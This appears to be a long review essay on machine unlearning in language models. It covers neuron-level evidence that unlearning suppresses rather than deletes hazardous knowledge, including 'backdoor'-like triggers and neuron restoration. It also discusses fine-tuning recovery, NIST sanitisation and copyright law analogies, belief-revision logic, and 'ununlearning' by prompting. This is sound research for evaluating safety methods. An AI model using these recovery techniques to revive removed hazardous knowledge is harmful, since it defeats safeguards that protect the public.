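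A neuron in these models computes a single number from the activations and adds a fixed list of values multiplied by that number. Researchers can therefore study both what makes a neuron respond and what it contributes when it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the same thing in both cases because the tool is named John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is named John. Deleting this neuron to make the model worse at hacking would also damage its knowledge of the Bible.

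The detailed figures on unlearning come from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). It reports that the researchers tested 23 unlearned models in two ways. In the usual test, where a model chooses A, B, C or D, some of the models did little better than guessing. In the other test, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the wording of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

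The difference between the tests suggests that some training damages the step from recognising an answer to picking its letter. It is less clear how much knowledge the second test reveals. Random ranking would put the right answer first a quarter of the time, but a model that had never read about cybersecurity would probably do better, since the wording of an answer can hint that it is correct. 新智元 reports no result for such a model. The test also doesn't show whether the other nine models lost the information or still contain it in a form this test can't detect.

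Researchers looked inside the models and found two main mechanisms suppressing the answers, which suggests that much of the knowledge survived.

In some models, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the internal computation, while the model works normally on other subjects. Shone and Dunlap call this "backdoor"-like, because it resembles the trigger phrases that attackers create with poisoned data. The noise in Zephyr fits this description well. According to 新智元, the methods that look most successful in the usual test belong to this family, which is a problem for anyone who chooses between methods by their WMDP scores.

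The researchers made a measurement much like the one on Zephyr for two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When the researchers subtracted that direction, the right answer ranked first on 72 to 84 percent of the questions, up from 32 to 47 percent. A single direction holds far too little detail to encode the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have come from the rest of the model.

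The other mechanism blocks an answer near the output. The article attributes it to gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to survive later fine-tuning. In these models, the right answer seems to emerge about halfway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Training caused this partly by increasing the activity of neurons that were already active on every kind of text, by a factor of 3 to 50, or several hundred in TAR.

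This fits the losses of gradient ascent and NPO. Both depend only on the model's output probabilities, so a change just before the output lowers them as effectively as a change to whatever stores the fact. Changing a neuron that is active on all text is also an easy way to lower them, since it can affect every example in the forget set. NPO is more stable than gradient ascent because it does less damage to the rest of the model, but nothing in its formula directs the changes to where the fact is stored.

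Very few neurons could be responsible for suppressing some answers. In several of the unlearned models, the researchers returned a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons, or about one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

Before they were restored, the few dozen neurons were probably blocking answers that the rest of the model still computed. The restored neurons came from the original model, so they may instead have brought the knowledge back with them, but the companion study makes this unlikely. In it, Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get even one fact wrong. 新智元 puts the number at 44 to 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, so a few dozen neurons could hardly contain the answers to a whole set of questions about cybersecurity.

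A few dozen neurons control whether an answer appears, but the fact itself draws on many more, and several of those may each be enough to recall it. A developer who cut out those few dozen would therefore not necessarily remove the dangerous knowledge.

The companion study also shows how a model can behave after losing a fact more thoroughly. When the researchers disabled the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A model may therefore give a confident wrong answer because it has lost the fact or because it has learned to avoid it.

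### Networks small enough to read

Even the best of these measurements leaves some doubt about what a language model's weights contain. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* by studying networks small enough to read directly. A typical network has sixteen inputs, each on or off, and should output yes if all four inputs in any of four particular groups are on. Each group represents a concept. After training, some first-layer neurons have visibly large weights on the inputs of a group, so anyone can see which groups the network encodes.

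Kodama and colleagues made networks unlearn one group until they never recognised it, while keeping as much of their recognition of the other groups as possible. They used gradient ascent without a retain term, and also task vectors. To make a task vector, a researcher trains a copy of the network to do better on the target and records how each weight changed. Subtracting these changes from the original network's weights should make it worse on the target.

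They then compared the weights for the forgotten group before and after, using a distance that is 0 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. After gradient ascent, the distance was 0.000 for the neurons that detect groups and 0.002 for the neurons that prevent false alarms. After task vectors, it was 0.004 and 0.017. The networks had stopped recognising the group altogether, but the weights that encoded it still pointed in almost the same direction. When they instead trained a fresh network to imitate the old one on examples that left out the group, the distance was about 1.

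Such a small change can have a total effect because a network of this kind outputs yes only when a sum passes a threshold, and a slight weakening can leave the sum just short every time. The distance also doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so it would not change if they all shrank by the same proportion. Even then, the pattern of the weights would still show which inputs belong together.

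These networks also help explain why fine-tuning on some facts revives others. Kodama and colleagues trained the altered networks further on only the remaining groups. Within 60 passes through the data, the forgotten group had largely come back in 46 percent of the networks altered by gradient ascent and 83 percent of those altered by task vectors. It never came back in the fresh networks.

Further training on unrelated groups pulled the network back towards its original weights, so the recovery was not just random movement undoing a fragile change. The researchers measured how much of the movement in the weights lay along the line between the altered weights and the original ones. For four weights, random movement would give an average of about 42 percent. When the further training used unrelated groups, they found between 96 and 100 percent for task vectors and similar results for gradient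 ascent.

These percentages don't transfer to a language model, which is vastly larger and has much less tidy concepts. But the experiment does show that gradient ascent can bring a score down to zero while leaving the information in the weights. The information is directly visible there, so no one has to infer its presence from a recovery attack. This agrees with a separate experiment on language models, in which Anthropic reports that an unlearning technique applied after training "only suppressed the knowledge".

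### Putting the features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared twelve unlearning methods on an image classifier. The network was first trained on a very large collection of pictures, then trained to sort smaller collections into ten classes. Each method had to make it forget one class, such as birds. In each layer they studied, the researchers identified 20 features, or patterns of activity, that mark a picture as a bird. Switching these off in the original network lowered its accuracy on birds by more than 80 percentage points and changed its accuracy on other classes by less than one point.

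They then showed the same pictures to the original and the unlearned network, and moved the bird features in the unlearned one towards their original values:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If the network now answered "bird", they concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class without deleting it. The table gives the percentage of bird pictures classified correctly for five of the methods. The network has twelve layers.

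| Method | After unlearning | Restored at layer 8 | At layer 9 | At layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| SSD, which weakens selected weights | 1.3 | 2.2 | 26.4 | 48.3 |
| EU-K, which resets whole layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining the pretrained network without birds | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

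With restoration at layer 10, eight of the twelve methods rose above 80 percent, and the same eight did so when the task was to forget petrol pumps in a different collection.

I don't think this proves that eight methods left the information in place. The restored features come from the original network, which has already recognised a bird in the picture, and the formula then exaggerates them. At layer 10, the test measures whether the last two layers still turn bird features into the answer "bird". It does not show that the unlearned network still detects birds itself.

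The last row of the table is ambiguous in the same way. Jang and colleagues attribute the result to pretraining. The network's pretraining data included birds, so retraining only the later stage, on the ten classes, leaves its general representation of birds intact. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to be careful about calling a model "retrained" when only its fine-tuning has been repeated. But a network that was never trained on birds at any stage might also respond to features taken from one that was. Only a test on such a network could distinguish the two explanations.

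EU-K's perfect result calls for similar caution. The method resets a network's last layers and retrains them on the remaining classes, but leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The old bird features could still be recoverable from those earlier layers, even if the new layers don't use them. Jang and colleagues also note that their findings come from one kind of image classifier and may not extend to language models.

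Even so, the twelve methods differ greatly under the same test. Methods that mainly adjust the network's answers were easy to reverse, while those that weaken or reset weights in the layers that carry the features were much harder. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found something comparable in language models, with a "stark difference" in how well unlearning lasts depending on how researchers choose the parts of the model to train. Training the parts where a model looks up facts about a subject worked better than training parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output. The forgetting carried over better to new forms of question, and the facts were harder to teach again.

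## Does suppressing what a model says count as removing what it knows?

Most unlearning methods leave information in the weights that someone can recover. A developer could accept the evidence for this but argue that it is pedantic to say the model still contains a fact if recovering it would take more money and skill than anyone would ever spend. People who erase computer drives take a similar view.

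### Erasing a drive by losing the key

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells federal agencies how to dispose of drives that have held sensitive data. Its current guidance, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". It covers a method called cryptographic erase, which suits drives that encrypt everything they store. The owner destroys the key, a long secret number without which nobody can read the data. This takes a fraction of a second and leaves the encrypted data on the drive.

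The protection comes from the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one.

Destroying the encryption key removes no information from the drive by Deeb and Roger's definition, because the scrambled data still depends on what the records contained. An examiner with unlimited time could try every key until one produced readable text.

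If the drive came from a hospital, its patients would have little reason to care about that examiner, because their records are gone for every purpose that could affect them. The same reasoning seems to apply to models. If no one could feasibly recover a woman's phone number through prompting, retraining or inspection, she is as well protected as the patients, even if the weights still contain the number in principle.

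The main argument against treating suppression as removal is that a disposition still exists when something keeps it from showing. A glass in protective packing is still fragile, and somebody can unpack it. This argument has less force against cryptographic erase, which destroys the key needed to decrypt the data. Both sides could agree that suppression amounts to removal when nobody can undo it, including the person who did it.

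Even then, the claim is partly a prediction. Recovering the data takes as much effort as guessing the key or breaking the encryption algorithm, whichever is easier. A mathematician who found a weakness in the algorithm could read drives that their owners thought they had erased years earlier. Similarly, anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can attack it later with methods that did not exist when its developer released it.

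### Does unlearning lose the key?

Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three grades of sanitisation in a July 2025 draft of the guidance. The last column of the table gives a suggested nearest equivalent of each grade for a language model.

| Grade | Who cannot recover the data | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Someone using simple techniques through the drive's ordinary interface | A hosted model that doesn't reveal the information to people who prompt it |
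| Purge | A state-of-the-art laboratory, although the drive may still be usable | An open-weight model from which no expert can recover the information |
| Destroy | A state-of-the-art laboratory, and nobody can use the drive again | Deleting every copy of the model |

On some simple devices, a factory reset deletes only the pointers to files and leaves the files themselves. NIST still counts this as clearing if users can't retrieve the files through the ordinary interface. So NIST does recognise something like suppression, but only as the weakest grade of data removal. Unlearning methods can fail to meet even that grade, since Gupta and colleagues got supposedly forgotten facts out of models with prompts alone.

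Cryptographic erase counts as purging, a much more demanding standard that current unlearning methods fall far short of. A model altered with RMU returned to the level of an unfiltered model after 50 steps of training, whereas guessing the encryption key would take five trillion years. Some newer methods resist retraining better, but they have faced only a few tests, while cryptographers have spent decades trying to break the standard encryption algorithms.

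The draft also sets conditions for relying on cryptographic erase, and unlearning has trouble meeting each of them. One is that the owner must destroy every copy of the key, including backups. For a model, the equivalent of a key is anything that would restore the information. A copy of the original weights would restore it, and Li and colleagues' proposal to let approved users access the unaltered model requires somebody to keep a copy. Often an attacker doesn't need the original weights. Deeb and Roger recovered the dates of some historical events by retraining a model on the dates of others, which anyone can look up.

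Cryptographic erase is unreliable if the owner turned on encryption only after storing sensitive data, because unencrypted data may remain on the drive. Unlearning always comes after the model has learned the material, so a closer equivalent to cryptographic erase would be a model whose developer planned before training to keep some of its knowledge separable. Aslam and colleagues recommend this kind of planning, which includes recording where data came from and building models in parts that developers can retrain or alter separately.

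Chandramouli and Hibbard also prefer erasing a whole drive to erasing part of it, because data may have spread to places the owner doesn't know about. They allow exceptions, such as when a data centre wants to erase one customer's files from a shared drive. Partial erasure works best if the drive encrypts each section with its own key. Unlearning is always partial, but a model's weights have no such sections, since one neuron can be involved in processing text about both hacking and the Bible.

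The developer is therefore right that removal can be relative to effort, but this doesn't help present methods. It also means a claim of removal is incomplete until it specifies an attacker. Shankar and colleagues use three categories from computer security. A black-box attacker can only send prompts, a gray-box attacker also knows something about the model's design or how its developer made it unlearn, and a white-box attacker has full access to the model. They note that most published tests assume a black-box attacker, even though the design of every major open model family is public. A developer might be able to support the narrower claim that a model has unlearned something as far as people who can only send prompts are concerned.

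### A promise is not a lost key

Some people would object even to suppression that never failed. Aslam and colleagues imagine a state that collects detailed records of its citizens' whereabouts and promises never to use or share them. However convincing the promise, the citizens would object that the state should not have the records at all. Aslam and colleagues argue that people may reasonably object in the same way to a model that encodes information about them, even if a perfect filter keeps it from revealing that information.

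The example is persuasive partly because a later government might break the promise. Suppose instead that the state had encrypted the records and destroyed every copy of the key. Citizens could still complain that it had collected the records, but it would be odd to complain that it still had them, since no official could ever read them. A promise, by contrast, leaves the state able to read them. The example is therefore a good argument against any suppression that the model's owner can lift, including every filter that a developer puts on its own hosted model.

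Aslam and colleagues separate three modes of not knowing or forgetting:

- never knowing something, or forgetting it so exactly that no difference remains;
- knowing something and then forgetting it imperfectly;
- knowing something but choosing not to act on it.

They connect each mode with an idea from philosophy and ask which complaints it can satisfy.

### Never knowing

Aslam and colleagues use epistemic innocence to defend never knowing something. They argue that knowing less or believing something false is sometimes acceptable, or even necessary, to reach a better state of knowledge overall. For example, an examiner who doesn't know whose essay she is marking may judge it more accurately.

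They apply the idea to Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Version 1.5 was trained on LAION-5B, a vast collection of web images that included a lot of explicit material. For version 2.0, the company filtered the images more strictly and trained a new model from scratch, which was less able to produce explicit images.

Epistemic innocence seems the wrong defence of this decision. The examiner's ignorance helps her judge essays, but training on fewer explicit pictures did not improve the new model's knowledge. Aslam and colleagues say that its performance suffered in some respects. The decision benefited the people whom such images might harm, which is enough to justify it without any gain in knowledge.

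The case is better evidence of what a company can do. Artists had objected that Stable Diffusion imitated their styles, and demanded that Stability AI remove their work from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, confirmed that it had still trained version 2.0 on their work. Stability AI was already paying for a new training run to deal with another complaint, but it did not address the artists' complaint.

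Aslam and colleagues rely here on the principle that "ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do the impossible. You can't fairly demand that a friend forget your embarrassing behaviour, because people can't erase memories at will. A company can retrain a model, so people can fairly demand more of it, but a demand can be possible to meet and still be unreasonable. Bogen and colleagues point out that many thousands of people might ask a developer to delete their data, and that retraining to meet those requests would be a heavy burden even if the developer handled them in batches. The artists had a stronger case than most because the company was retraining anyway.

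The Verge reported in 2022 that Stable Diffusion 2 had made it harder to copy artists, even though their pictures were still in the training data. This helped artists who objected to the imitations, but not those who objected to the use of their pictures. Copies of version 1.5 also continued to circulate, and changing a later model could not affect what those copies had learned.

### A duty to forget

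Aslam and colleagues classify most unlearning methods as imperfect forgetting. They suggest that a disposition to forget false or harmful information can be an intellectual virtue, like open-mindedness. They also draw on the philosopher Rima Basu, who argued in *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022) that people can have a moral duty to forget, especially when remembering would unjustly limit who someone can be. Examples include expunging a young person's arrest record and letting the memory of a friend's past bad behaviour fade.

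A natural objection is that nobody can forget at will, so the real duty must be to avoid holding the past against someone. The difference between forgetting and not holding the past against someone hardly matters for a considerate friend, but it matters more for a language model, as the case of Dorian shows.

The anonymous posts that falsely accused Dorian of fraud are no longer on the web, so the model that learned from them may be one of the few places where the accusation remains. The accusation appears in the model's answers even when people ask about something else. Dorian doesn't want everything about him removed from the model, since it also learned that he is an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

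Suppose the developer trains the model never to mention Dorian and fraud together, and a bank then uses it to rank loan applicants. If the association is still in the weights, the model might rank him lower without mentioning fraud, and a filter on its answers would not catch this. Under the functional definition of knowing, a model that can act on an accusation still has it, even if it never repeats it. How often suppressed associations influence decisions this way is an open question.

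The duty to forget is therefore more than a duty of tact, but it is hard to carry out because approximate methods may leave traces and Dorian can't check whether they have. A reasonable developer might filter answers about him immediately and exclude the posts from its next model's training data. Until then, the filter would protect him from most readers, but not from the bank.

### Knowing but not acting

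Aslam and colleagues discuss knowledge that someone has but doesn't use in terms of epistemic responsibility, the idea that people should reflect on how they use what they know. They accept that machines may not have such responsibilities. A model behind a filter doesn't decide to be discreet, so any responsibility lies with the company that chose to install the filter and can remove it.

Their example is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, including code under the GPL, a licence that permits reuse on certain conditions. Users found that it could produce near copies of existing code, which raised concerns about broken licences and missing credit. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub added a filter to block exact matches with known public code, but did not retrain the model.

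If programmers complain that a model reproduces their code, filtering its output is a sensible response, because the harm occurs when a copy reaches a user. A filter that blocks only exact matches is too narrow, since it can miss a copy with a few variables renamed. Even a perfect filter would not help a programmer who objects to the model being trained on the code at all.

Filters also pose a problem for anyone who objects to the system holding the information at all. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter needs to recognise Spiderman to block him, so it probably has to learn from pictures of him. A developer could then remove Spiderman from the image generator and still have him elsewhere in the system, in the filter. In Dorian's case, the filter might need a list containing his name and the accusation.

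### What the right to be forgotten requires

European law on the right to be forgotten began with suppression. In 2014, Mario Costeja González won a case against Google over search results about his past financial difficulties. Google had to stop listing certain links in searches for his name, but the newspaper that had published the information could leave it online.

In a 2019 case between Google and France's data protection authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law required such delisting on the versions of Google's search engine for all EU countries, but not on every version worldwide. If necessary, Google also had to take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name. A determined reader could still find the page with different search terms or from outside the EU,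 so the court, like NIST, accepted an obstacle that would defeat a certain level of effort.

Delisting suited the complaint, which was about how easily a search for someone's name turned up an old story. It is unclear how far the ruling helps a developer that wants to filter its model's answers. The newspaper had its own reasons for keeping the story, and Google did not control the archive. A developer controls both the filter and the model's weights, so it can't say the information is in someone else's archive.

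In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights contain no personal data. A model breaks text into fragments and learns mathematical relationships between them, which the authority did not regard as stored information about any particular person. In its view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. On that view, the woman could ask a developer to stop its chatbot printing her phone number, but not to alter the weights.

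In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024. It advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining that data through prompts, is insignificant, given all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

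The Board has the better argument, because whether someone can recover a phone number from a model matters more than how the model stores it. Nobody can see a face in the numbers that make up a compressed photograph, but the photograph still contains the face because a computer can restore it.

The Board's test also gives some legal support to the comparison with a lost key, because it treats information that nobody is likely to recover as absent. The result depends on who would want the information. Few people would retrain a model to find a stranger's phone number, but someone trying to make a weapon might go to much more trouble, so an unlearning method that is good enough for the phone number might not be enough for weapons knowledge. This fits the view that hazardous knowledge needs deeper forgetting, although a celebrity's phone number might also attract a determined attacker.

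### Do a model's weights contain a song?

Courts have addressed the contents of weights most directly in copyright cases, because storing a work can count as copying it. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. The court found copying both in the model's memorisation of the lyrics and in its answers to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

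In a case against OpenAI, the judges at the Regional Court of Munich I thought it unnecessary to decide how memorisation works. They found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models, in the translation given by Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Users had not needed deceptive prompts to get the lyrics out. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics as probability values. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

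Ebbinghaus had argued similarly that an idea we can recall must have been somewhere in the meantime. The same presiding judge, Elke Schwager, used this reasoning again in July 2026 in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* (2026), Schwager said that copyright could not vanish between training on a song and producing a recognisable version of it.

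If storage itself infringes copyright, a filter is an incomplete remedy, because it would prevent new copies in the model's answers but leave the stored copy in place. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model, and suggests filters, licences and retraining as possible responses. The word "reproducibly" might still give developers a defence. If unlearning made it impossible for anyone to reproduce the lyrics, OpenAI could argue that the weights no longer held a copy in the court's sense.

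In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik objects that the court confused training with copying. Wyczik thinks the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" too far by including incidental memorisation, and undermined the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The objection is weaker for a model that recites particular lyrics when a user simply asks for them than for one that has only learned general patterns in songs.

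A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, claimed that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* explains that the court held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and Stable Diffusion never had. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) notes that training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but the court found that the weights stored only learned patterns and features.

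The two rulings differ less than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests by presenting them as directly contradictory. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty had not claimed that the model stored copies of its pictures, so the parties did not dispute that question. The parties in the Munich case did, and GEMA had the model's answers as evidence. A judge could consistently hold that one model contains certain lyrics it can recite and that another contains no copies of the pictures it was trained on.

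The London court also declined to infer what a model contains from how it was trained. Even if the training involved infringement, the resulting model was not necessarily an infringing copy.

None of these rulings is final. *KI-Urteil*, a July 2026 report on the Suno case from the German music site laut.de, said that the OpenAI judgment was still under appeal and that Suno was considering its own appeal. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying it had "a real prospect of success", according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026.

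Other cases have focused on what models output. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American case brought by authors, Taylor Wessing's lawyers found no analysis by the court of whether weights are copies. The court considered memorisation only because a model that repeated passages from books might harm sales of those books. In Europe, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its chatbot Gemini that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

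### Having it, saying it and helping someone do harm

Whether suppression is enough depends on which of three complaints somebody has. One is that the model contains something, as when the woman objects to a company keeping her number after she withdrew consent. Suppression resolves this only if even the company can't reverse it. No current unlearning method guarantees this, so she has a reason to ask for a model trained without her data. No kind of forgetting undoes past use, which is why the Munich court found Suno liable for damages as well as ordering it to stop. Some material should not be in a model's training data regardless of what the model outputs. Bogen and colleagues cite images of child sexual abuse as a case where removal may be necessary but not sufficient.

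Another complaint is about what the model outputs. A publisher that wants a chatbot to stop reciting lyrics can accept suppression if it works on the prompts people actually use. Removing data may even be a worse remedy, since an image generator trained without Disney's own pictures could still produce images of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues suggest that how someone obtained an output may also matter legally, such as whether it took an unusual, adversarial prompt.

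The third complaint is that the model enables harm, and knowing what it contains or says isn't enough to tell whether it does. A model can recite a textbook fact about a virus without making anyone more dangerous, while another that refuses to discuss the virus might help fix a failed experiment whose purpose the user has disguised. Bogen and colleagues add that people can use innocuous outputs in harmful ways that no one changing the model could anticipate. To address this complaint, suppression has to withstand the people most likely to cause the harm. For an open-weight model, they may include experts who can retrain it, so the appropriate standard is closer to purging a drive than to clearing it.

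An artist may object that a company used her pictures, that its model imitates her style, or both. Aslam and colleagues propose that developers state which kind of forgetting they are attempting and, if it is weaker than never knowing, explain why the stronger kind isn't worth doing. Under that rule, Stability AI would have had to explain why it retrained without explicit pictures but kept the artists' work.

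## Can a model unlearn what it can work out again?

Even if a developer removed every separate trace of a fact from a model's weights, the fact might still follow from others the model had kept. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but has kept the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The model could recover the lost fact with very little reasoning.

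### Giving up a belief

Logicians worked on this problem long before anyone tried to remove knowledge from a language model. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) set out what is still the core theory of contraction, which is the removal of a belief from a body of beliefs.

Suppose someone believes that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit, and that if it has one, it is a volcano. Together these beliefs imply that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so the person cannot give up that conclusion without also giving up at least one of them, and logic does not determine which.

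The theory starts by listing the largest sets of the person's beliefs that do not imply q. Here there are two, one containing only p and the other only "if p then q". The person picks whichever of these sets seem most worth keeping, and retains the beliefs that all the chosen sets share. Picking one set therefore keeps one belief, but someone who can't decide and picks both keeps neither, because the two sets share no beliefs.

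According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Gärdenfors later proposed that people choose by giving up their least entrenched beliefs, meaning those least useful for explaining and investigating things. Laws of nature are usually more entrenched than single facts, so people should give up the belief about Fuji's crater before the belief about how craters form. A developer would probably make the same choice, since a model that unlearned how craters form would get much more of its geology wrong.

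### The recovery postulate

The theory lays down six basic postulates for contraction. Most sound innocuous, such as the rule that giving up a belief should not add any new ones. Fermé (1998), in a paper also titled *On the Logic of Theory Change*, says that the postulate called recovery has caused the most controversy. Let K be everything a person believes, K ÷ p what remains after they give up p, and + the addition of a belief together with everything that then follows. Recovery requires that

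K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Someone who gives up p and later accepts it again should get back everything they believed at the start. This requirement is meant to stop people from giving up more beliefs than they have to. It seems right for a woman who thinks she has lost the dollar in her pocket and then finds it.

Recovery seems wrong in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. By recovery, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

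This happens because the theory assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A reader who believes that Cleopatra had a son therefore also believes the weaker claim that if she had a child, she had a son. That claim doesn't help prove that she had a child, so the reader doesn't need to drop it when giving up the belief that she had one. If the reader later learns that she did have a child, it follows from the remaining claim that she had a son.

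*Recovery recovered* defends the postulate by arguing that people in such examples mean to give up more than they say. The reader presumably means to drop everything that rested on the novel, including the leftover claim. Requests for unlearning can be vague in the same way. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

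Recovery would be a defect in an unlearning method, even if it has merits for people. Someone who gives up a belief may turn out to have been right, so it is sensible for them to keep as much as possible. But a developer who removes a dangerous fact, along with others that depend on it, does not want users to restore them all by typing that one fact into a prompt.

It is hard to avoid recovery without losing too much. In an alternative called severe withdrawal, no two beliefs are fully independent, however unrelated they are. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then for at least one of these beliefs, giving it up means losing the other too. Unlearning methods that damage unrelated abilities have a similar fault.

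### Basic and derived beliefs

Sven Ove Hansson and others avoid the problem by separating basic beliefs from derived ones. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no independent reason to believe it. If they give up the first belief, they should give up the second too. In the Cleopatra case, the leftover claim about a son was derived, so it is dropped along with the novel's other claims and can't restore the belief that she had a son.

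This approach also gives a way to remove a belief, which is to find every minimal set of basic beliefs that implies it and delete at least one belief from each set. For a model, that means finding every route it could take to the unwanted fact and blocking each one.

A model's answers don't reveal which of its beliefs are basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, whereas Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob no longer does. Before that, they would have given the same answers about whether the party would support the subsidy and whether Smith would vote for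 it. Two models could likewise give the same answers but respond quite differently when one fact is removed, because one model had read a conclusion that the other had worked out.

The theory fits language models poorly in one respect, because they don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The small Llama model's contradictory answers about platypuses showed this. The philosopher Isaac Levi made a similar point about people, taking the theory to describe what they are committed to believing, which is far more than they actually believe.

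For unlearning, the commitments matter more, because a model that writes out intermediate steps can reach conclusions it would miss if it had to answer at once, with no change to its weights. A person or a stronger model can also collect the premises from its answers and do the reasoning. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal leads to the same conclusion. If Mount Fuji were not a volcano, books would not describe its volcanic crater, so a model that remembers the crater still holds information about whether Mount Fuji is a volcano.

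### The tiger and the zebra

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this problem limits even perfect unlearning. They divide knowledge into axioms, the simplest features a model has learned, and theorems, the concepts it can build from them. In their example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

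Suppose a developer makes a model forget tigers completely. The model still has "big" and "striped", because it needs them for zebras, and it still has "cat". A user can therefore write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, and X the forbidden material, the user looks for a prompt such that

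M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

With the right prompt, the altered model therefore responds to the forbidden material much as the original did. The more serious example is a model that has never seen the word "bomb". If it retains enough knowledge of chemistry, it may be able to derive a recipe when a user describes a substance with the relevant properties, under any name.

The argument applies equally to a model that never saw the forbidden material, because it depends on the material that remains. Retraining a model without any mention of tigers would leave the same features in place. Shumailov and colleagues therefore conclude that developers who want to prevent misuse will also need to filter prompts and answers, although they expect such filters to be imperfect too. They explicitly leave privacy out of the argument. A user who types a woman's phone number into a prompt already has it, so they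 learn nothing when the model repeats it.

*UnUnlearning* presents an argument but no experiment, and the tiger example makes the argument look stronger than it is. A definition restores only what follows from it. "A big striped cat" is enough to recognise a tiger in a photograph, but it doesn't imply that tigers live in Sumatra or swim well, so the user would have to supply those facts. Similarly, a user who wanted help with a weapon would have to supply every necessary detail that doesn't follow from what the model has kept. Ununlearning is more worrying when the user needs to supply fewer details.

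Shumailov and colleagues also say that no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never training on it. This is true of removal, but suppression might sometimes protect more than leaving the knowledge out of training. After RMU, for instance, hazardous text in a prompt might scramble the model's internal activity, whereas a model that had never seen such text could process it normally. A developer might therefore have a reason to prefer suppression as a defense against people who can only send prompts.

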